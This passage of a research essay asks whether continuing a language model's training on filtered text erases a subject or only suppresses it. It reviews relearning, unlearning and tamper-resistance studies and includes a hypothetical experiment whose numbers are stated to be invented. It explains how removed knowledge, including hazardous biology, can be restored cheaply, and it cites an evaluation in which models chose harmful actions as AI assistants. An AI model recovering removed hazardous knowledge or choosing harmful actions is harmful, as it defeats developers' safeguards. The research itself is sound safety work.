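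Differences between the tests may also partly explain the contrast with Deeb and Roger's 88%. Singh and colleagues asked open questions and retrained on different historical subjects, while Deeb and Roger used multiple-choice questions and, for the dated events, retrained on more facts of the same kind. Hu and colleagues found that a model unlearned with RMU soon recovered on multiple-choice questions but not on sentence completion. A multiple-choice test might therefore reveal more surviving knowledge in Singh and colleagues' model. A linear probe that found nothing would be weaker evidence of erasure. Deeb and Roger point out that probes fail on models unlearned with RMU, even though clever prompting can still draw out the knowledge.

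## What recovery curves show about models continued on filtered text

Suppose a developer continues pretraining a released language model on text without football, and afterwards the model can't answer questions about football. The developer would like to treat it as a model that never read about football, because training one from scratch takes far more computing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights. Each run used about 550 billion tokens and took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a widely used AI chip. At that rate, continuing a finished model for 20 billion tokens would take about 730 hours.

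Whether a model continued on filtered text is good enough depends on its purpose. If it only has to write text without football in it, only its outputs matter. If it has to resist relearning, or to show what a model can work out without having read about football, it should also relearn football no faster than a model that was never trained on the subject.

### The nearest evidence

Nobody appears to have published a relearning test that compares a large language model later trained further on filtered text with a control trained on filtered text from the start. Unlearning researchers train models further on retained text alone, but mostly as a baseline for other methods. For example, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a baseline that trains the model for one pass over the retained examples, on the assumption that it will naturally forget the rest.

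The closest direct test is still Luo and colleagues' bilingual model, which lost most of its advantage in relearning French within 1,000 steps of training on English. But that model had only 34 million weights, and it forgot a whole language rather than a single subject.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, ran a related experiment on Pythia-160M, a language model with about 160 million weights. They trained it for 10,500 steps on web text and 2,000 steps on sorting news articles into four topics. The sorting steps came in one block, and only the position of that block differed between versions. They then trained a new final layer on the sorting task until it reached a set loss. Versions trained on sorting later in the run tended to need fewer steps, and the number dropped sharply when the block came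 near the end. The effect was smaller on a second task, which involved generating text.

Relearning generally got slower as the gap since practice grew. Total training was the same in every version, which makes a general loss of plasticity an unlikely explanation. But the experiment lacked a control that had never practised the task, so it can't show whether any savings remained after the longest gaps.

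### Relearning after filtering from the start

There is much more evidence about models trained on filtered text from the start, and it gives some idea of the standard a continued model would have to meet.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing biology. But all the runs used the same learning rate, so another rate might have restored the knowledge sooner.

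They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the missing subject. The filtered models got no better at the biology questions, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Unrelated articles can't teach the missing facts, so training on them is a simple first test for a continued model. If its knowledge of football returns after training on text about something else, the knowledge was still there, and no control is needed to show it.

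In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. In the strictest version, they replaced every token that a classifier marked as medical with a placeholder. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, using the learning rate that reached that level fastest.

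At the largest size, a model trained on text filtered by document needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover medical knowledge as a model that had unlearned medicine with RMU, and a model trained on text filtered by token needed 13 times as many. The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the other two, but its loss fell almost at once.

Rathi and Radford also report that an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model's medical loss with about 1/7,000 of the pretraining computation. This 7,000-fold difference measures how little medicine the filtered model learned in the first place, not how much computation relearning takes.

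*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used much the same medical test. Its filter removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of the tokens in the corpus. A model with about a billion weights trained on the filtered corpus then needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match one trained on the unfiltered corpus.

Results for protein models are similar. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as language models learn from text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained them without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing sequences. The largest model, with three billion weights, recovered after 14 to 24 exaFLOPs of computation (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). This was less than 0.5% of the computation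 used for pretraining and cost between $47 and $79.

| Study | Largest model tested | Relearning target | Cost after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Accuracy on biology questions | Resistance for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Unfiltered model's loss on medical papers | 1.5 times the cost after RMU (documents), 13 times (tokens) |
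| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Unfiltered model's loss on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, or $47 to $79 |

The token counts differ by a factor of about 3,000, but they measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes far less text than learning enough facts to answer questions. The model in the 0.10-million-token test also had much less pretraining, so it had to match a weaker unfiltered model.

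Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the 305-million-token fine-tuning runs, the most expensive of these recoveries, cost about $50, assuming that the text was already available. Filtering from the start is therefore a modest standard. A continued model that met it would be as hard to restore as a model that never learned the subject, but restoring it could still be inexpensive.

### Equal outputs and unequal relearning

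At best, continued training on filtered text would make a model's outputs identical to those of a model that never saw the subject. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether matching outputs would be enough to prevent quick relearning. They trained one model on everything and another without the unwanted material, such as Korean text or multiplication problems, then trained the first to imitate the second as closely as possible.

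A model that had an ability was trained to imitate one that had never had it. Their outputs came to match, but when both were then trained on the ability, the imitator regained it much faster than the other model learned it. A second imitator, which started from random weights, learned the ability about as slowly as the model it imitated. Because the two imitators had the same target but different starting weights, the faster one must have kept something from its earlier training. The experiments used small models, but they show that models with matching outputs don't always have matching knowledge.

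Lee and colleagues also added noise to the weights of an unlearned model, then trained it to imitate the unlearned model as it was before the noise was added. More noise made the model slower to relearn the removed material, but the damage took more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% of the computation. A developer who wants a continued model to lose a subject might therefore do better to damage the weights deliberately than to rely on disuse.

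#### Slow recovery without greater ignorance

Even if fast recovery exposes surviving knowledge, Glarou and Jaggi's main experiment is a good reason not to treat slow recovery as proof that the knowledge is gone. They trained models on filtered text, but after every 50 ordinary steps they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model, over 20 times as many as after filtering alone.

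Neither model had trained to predict the removed documents, and only the slower one had processed them. Its slower recovery must come at least partly from how suppression arranged its weights. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the suppressed model also had less medical knowledge.

A model's loss before retraining can be a very poor guide to how much retraining it needs to relearn. One experiment, on the smallest model tested, compared using separate optimizer averages for ordinary training and suppression with sharing one set. Sharing raised the loss on medical papers by 10.99 nats compared with an unfiltered model, while separate averages raised it by only 0.47. Yet relearning took about the same amount of retraining in both cases, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as after filtering alone. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of retraining.

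A toy network from Rosati and colleagues shows how one model can learn faster than another without remembering more. It multiplies its input x by two weights, so its output is a × b × x. The right output is x, which is either 1 or −1. If a is 0 and b is 1, the output is always zero, but one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes a to 1 and makes the network perfect. If both weights are 0, the output is also always zero, but the gradient for each weight is zero too, so the network never learns. Neither version starts with any information about the right answer, so the difference in speed doesn't come from memory.

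Rosati and colleagues argue that the same problem affects the comparison by O'Brien and colleagues. Some of a transformer's weights can change scale together without affecting its outputs. A filtered model had lagged behind the unfiltered model in learning a set of biology questions, but after Rosati and colleagues rescaled its weights in this way, it learned them about as well within 300 steps. They conclude that filtering may have little protective effect once scale is taken into account.

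That goes further than the evidence. The rescaled model still did somewhat worse on held-out questions, 54% against 60%. The runs were also far shorter than the original 10,000 steps and used plain gradient descent, and the effect might differ with Adam. But the result means that a difference in relearning speed between two models isn't a pure measure of what they know.

### An experiment to separate the possibilities

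A convincing test needs the original model, several checkpoints from its filtered training, and a matched control. The following experiment and all its numbers are invented.

A researcher takes a model with a billion weights that has trained on 300 billion tokens, continues training it on text with football removed, and saves copies after 1, 5, 20 and 80 billion tokens of this text. A control model of the same design trains from scratch on the original 300 billion tokens, filtered the same way. Another copy of the original model continues on unfiltered text with the same learning rates, to check that resuming training doesn't itself damage the model's football knowledge.

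The facts are the founding years of 1,000 football clubs, written as four-option questions. Knowing one club's founding year is almost no help in guessing another's. Following the approach of Deeb and Roger, the researcher retrains every model on 800 of the facts and holds out the other 200. The researcher records how many steps each model takes to answer 60% of the practised questions correctly when they are reworded, and its best score on the held-out facts during 500 steps. Every model also learns a set of invented facts about an unrelated subject, to test for loss of plasticity.

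Each run starts with a new optimizer, and the researcher tries several learning rates for each model because a single rate can hide a difference between models. At a rate of 0.00001, the copy from 5 billion tokens might need 400 steps and the control 430, but at 0.00003 they might need 120 and 240. For each model, the table uses the rate that took the fewest steps. Suppose all four filtered copies scored close to chance on football before retraining.

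| Model | Steps to learn practised facts | Best held-out score | Steps to learn invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 72% | 200 |
| After 1 billion filtered tokens | 10 | 70% | 200 |
| After 5 billion | 120 | 46% | 200 |
| After 20 billion | 240 | 29% | 200 |
| After 80 billion | 330 | 29% | 275 |
| Control, filtered from the start | 240 | 28% | 200 |

#### Immediate recovery

The knowledge is only suppressed in the copy saved after 1 billion tokens of filtered text. Ten steps of retraining on text about other clubs bring back nearly all the held-out founding years, which that text couldn't have taught. This copy therefore can't replace the control in any test that involves further training, and an unusual prompt might also bring the facts out.

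#### Partial savings

After 5 billion tokens of filtered text, the lapsed model needs 50% fewer steps than the control to learn the practised facts. On the held-out facts, it scores 18 points above the control, which is 41% of the original model's 44-point lead. The two percentages need not agree. The control was never trained on text about football, so the lapsed model may save steps because it retains the names of clubs, even if it has lost their founding years.

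The held-out score also doesn't show how the forgetting is distributed across questions. The model might remember some years perfectly and others not at all, or it might slightly prefer the right answer to every question. The researcher could distinguish these cases by measuring the log-odds of each answer and repeating the retraining with different random seeds.

#### A match with the control

The copy from 20 billion tokens best supports substitution because it learns the practised facts in as many steps as the control and scores almost the same on the held-out facts. It also learns the invented facts as fast as the control, so a loss of plasticity isn't hiding any savings.

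But 200 held-out questions are too few to show that the two scores match exactly. If the errors in the scores are independent, the 95% confidence interval for their difference is about 9 points either way, a fifth of the original model's lead. The researcher would need more facts or repeated runs to rule out a smaller remnant of the forgotten knowledge. A match would also apply only to this kind of fact and retraining. The model might still remember the rules of the game, for instance, or have stored founding years in a form that retraining on other clubs doesn't recover.

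#### Slower recovery than the control

After 80 billion tokens of filtered text, the model takes 330 steps to relearn the practised facts, while a model that has never read about football takes 240. Forgetting can't explain the extra 90 steps, because a model can't retain less about football than one that has never read about it. The cause is loss of plasticity. The model also takes 37.5% longer to learn the invented facts, and the same slowdown would raise 240 steps to 330.

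If the model had learned the invented facts at the normal speed, the delay would be specific to football. Filtered training might have made the right answers so unlikely that relearning had to undo a strong bias, as in the grammar experiment. The weights might also have a different scale in the parts of the network that matter for football.

Rosati and colleagues saw something like this in versions of a small model that had unlearned two of four news topics. These took 252 steps on average to relearn the topics, while a control that had never trained on the task took 75. The control was not a close match, because it was much worse at the other two topics. For one of the unlearned models, rescaling that left its outputs unchanged cut relearning from 280 steps to 25. A developer who had seen only the 280-step result would have greatly overestimated how secure the model was.

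### A short continuation at a low learning rate

Developers often continue training a model at a low learning rate to protect what it already does well. If noise causes erosion, this should protect the filtered-out subject even more, because reducing the learning rate by some factor multiplies the time to erosion by the square of that factor.

As an example, a model might be continued on 20 billion tokens in 5,000 steps, with a learning rate that falls steadily from 0.00001 to zero. The sum of the learning rates, which governs steady movement, is 0.025, and the sum of their squares, which governs random movement, is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. The table converts both sums into equivalent numbers of steps at the learning rate of 0.00006 that Luo and colleagues used for their bilingual model. It does the same for a run whose learning rate starts ten times higher.

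| Starting learning rate | Equivalent steps under a steady push | Equivalent steps under noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 417 | 46 |
| 0.0001 | 4,167 | 4,630 |

The bilingual model's encoding of French began to deteriorate after about 100 steps, and most of its savings were gone by 1,000. If noise was the cause, the low-rate run would stop before that deterioration began, and its model would probably recover the missing subject almost immediately. If the cause was a steady push from learning more English, the run would end while the savings were disappearing. At the higher rate, most of the savings would be gone under either explanation.

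The calculation can help choose which runs to test, but it can't replace the test. A billion-weight model may need to move its weights by a different distance before it loses a subject, and its original training was far longer. Training on text without football also pushes less directly against knowledge of football than training on English does against knowledge of French, so the steady push may be weaker than the conversion assumes.

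Trends across model sizes don't offer a reliable correction either. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, relearning after suppression took about 3 times as much training as relearning after filtering alone at 113 million weights and 20 times as much at a billion, so anyone who had tested only the smallest model would have badly underestimated the effect. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining, but Maiwald and colleagues found they needed more. One likely reason is that Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models on the same amount.

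### Documents that the filter misses

No filter catches everything. If football makes up 1% of the text and the filter removes 99% of the football, 20 billion tokens of continued training would still include 2 million tokens about football, or about 400 in each batch of 4 million. Spread so thinly, they would have much less effect than a dedicated round of retraining, but they are 20 times as many tokens as Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed to catch up on medical papers.

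Some of the leftover text would be in documents about other things. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from English training documents, some of which quoted a few words of French. A keyword filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues used also keeps any document with only one match. Text on related subjects can help too. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* points out that in TOFU, the standard set of invented authors, training on the retained authors alone may teach a model something about the forgotten ones.

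Documents that the filter misses are probably a bigger problem for a continued model than for one filtered from the start. A model that never learned about football learns roughly what each document contains, while a model that has forgotten football may relearn a few facts and also recover others that share the same directions in weight space. Occasional practice may also slow forgetting, as it did in Davidson and Mozer's repeated relearning experiments.

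The leftover text also limits suppression. If football falls from 1% of the text to 0.01%, the model should become about 100 times less likely to bring it up. Further training won't push the probability any lower, so the log-odds of mentioning football settle near −9.2 and relearning has less of a bias to undo.

A low learning rate may increase the effect of documents the filter missed. Cutting the rate to a tenth makes the updates from those documents about ten times weaker, but it slows forgetting caused by noise about a hundredfold. The little practice that remains would then have more time to repair the damage. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the hypothetical experiment could easily do so by restoring a known amount of the removed football text, such as 0.1% or 1%, in some runs and measuring how much the recovery curves change.

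A developer can also make the filter stricter. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work well if it removes anything that looks slightly suspicious and there is enough pretraining to make up for the harmless text it throws away. Losing harmless text matters less for a short continuation, which needs only a small part of the available text.

### Research that doesn't depend on erasure

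Many conclusions would hold even if continued training had only suppressed the model's knowledge. A researcher can measure how leaving football out of the training text changes the model's ordinary answers, whether it makes the model better or worse at mathematics, and how quickly the change appears. These results describe the model's current behavior, so they hold whatever its weights still contain, but they may not apply with different prompts or after further training.

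Claims about what a model can do without knowledge of a subject are much less secure. If the continued model reads a description of a match and correctly states the offside rule, it could be remembering the rule instead of inferring it, so a model that had never read about football might not be able to do the same. Tests that supply information in the prompt have the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer biology questions when given a passage that contained the answer, but a model with suppressed knowledge might pass the same test because the passage gave it a hint.

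The continued model's failure to work out the rule can be more informative than its success. If it still fails after retraining has restored as much football knowledge as it can, a model with no such knowledge would probably fail too. Failure before retraining doesn't support that conclusion, because suppression might be blocking an answer that a model without the knowledge could reach by reasoning.

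Linear probes can suggest that a continued model remembers something when it doesn't. Rathi and Radford's filtered models encoded medical and non-medical words differently enough for a probe to separate them almost as well as in an unfiltered model, but they did much worse at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A probe that can pick out football in a continued model is therefore evidence of memory only if it does better than the same probe in the control.

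The difference matters in research such as Tice and colleagues' study, which tested whether training on text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. On questions that each offered a safe action and a harmful one, a model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time, while a model trained from the start without most discussion of AI chose it 31% of the time.

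If someone trained the ordinary model further on text without AI and its score also fell to 31%, that would show that later training can change the behaviour. It wouldn't show that the model had lost what it learned from the earlier text, and the old behaviour might return after a little fine-tuning. If the score stayed at 45%, the earlier text might still be the cause, because its effect could have lasted through the further training.

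Tice and colleagues found that adding stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems only during the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit of adding them throughout. But this result may not apply to filtering, which removes examples instead of giving the model new ones to learn from. Researchers therefore have to test directly what happens when text is removed late in training. To claim that their findings also describe a model that never read the text, they also need the from-scratch control, at least at a model size they can afford to train.
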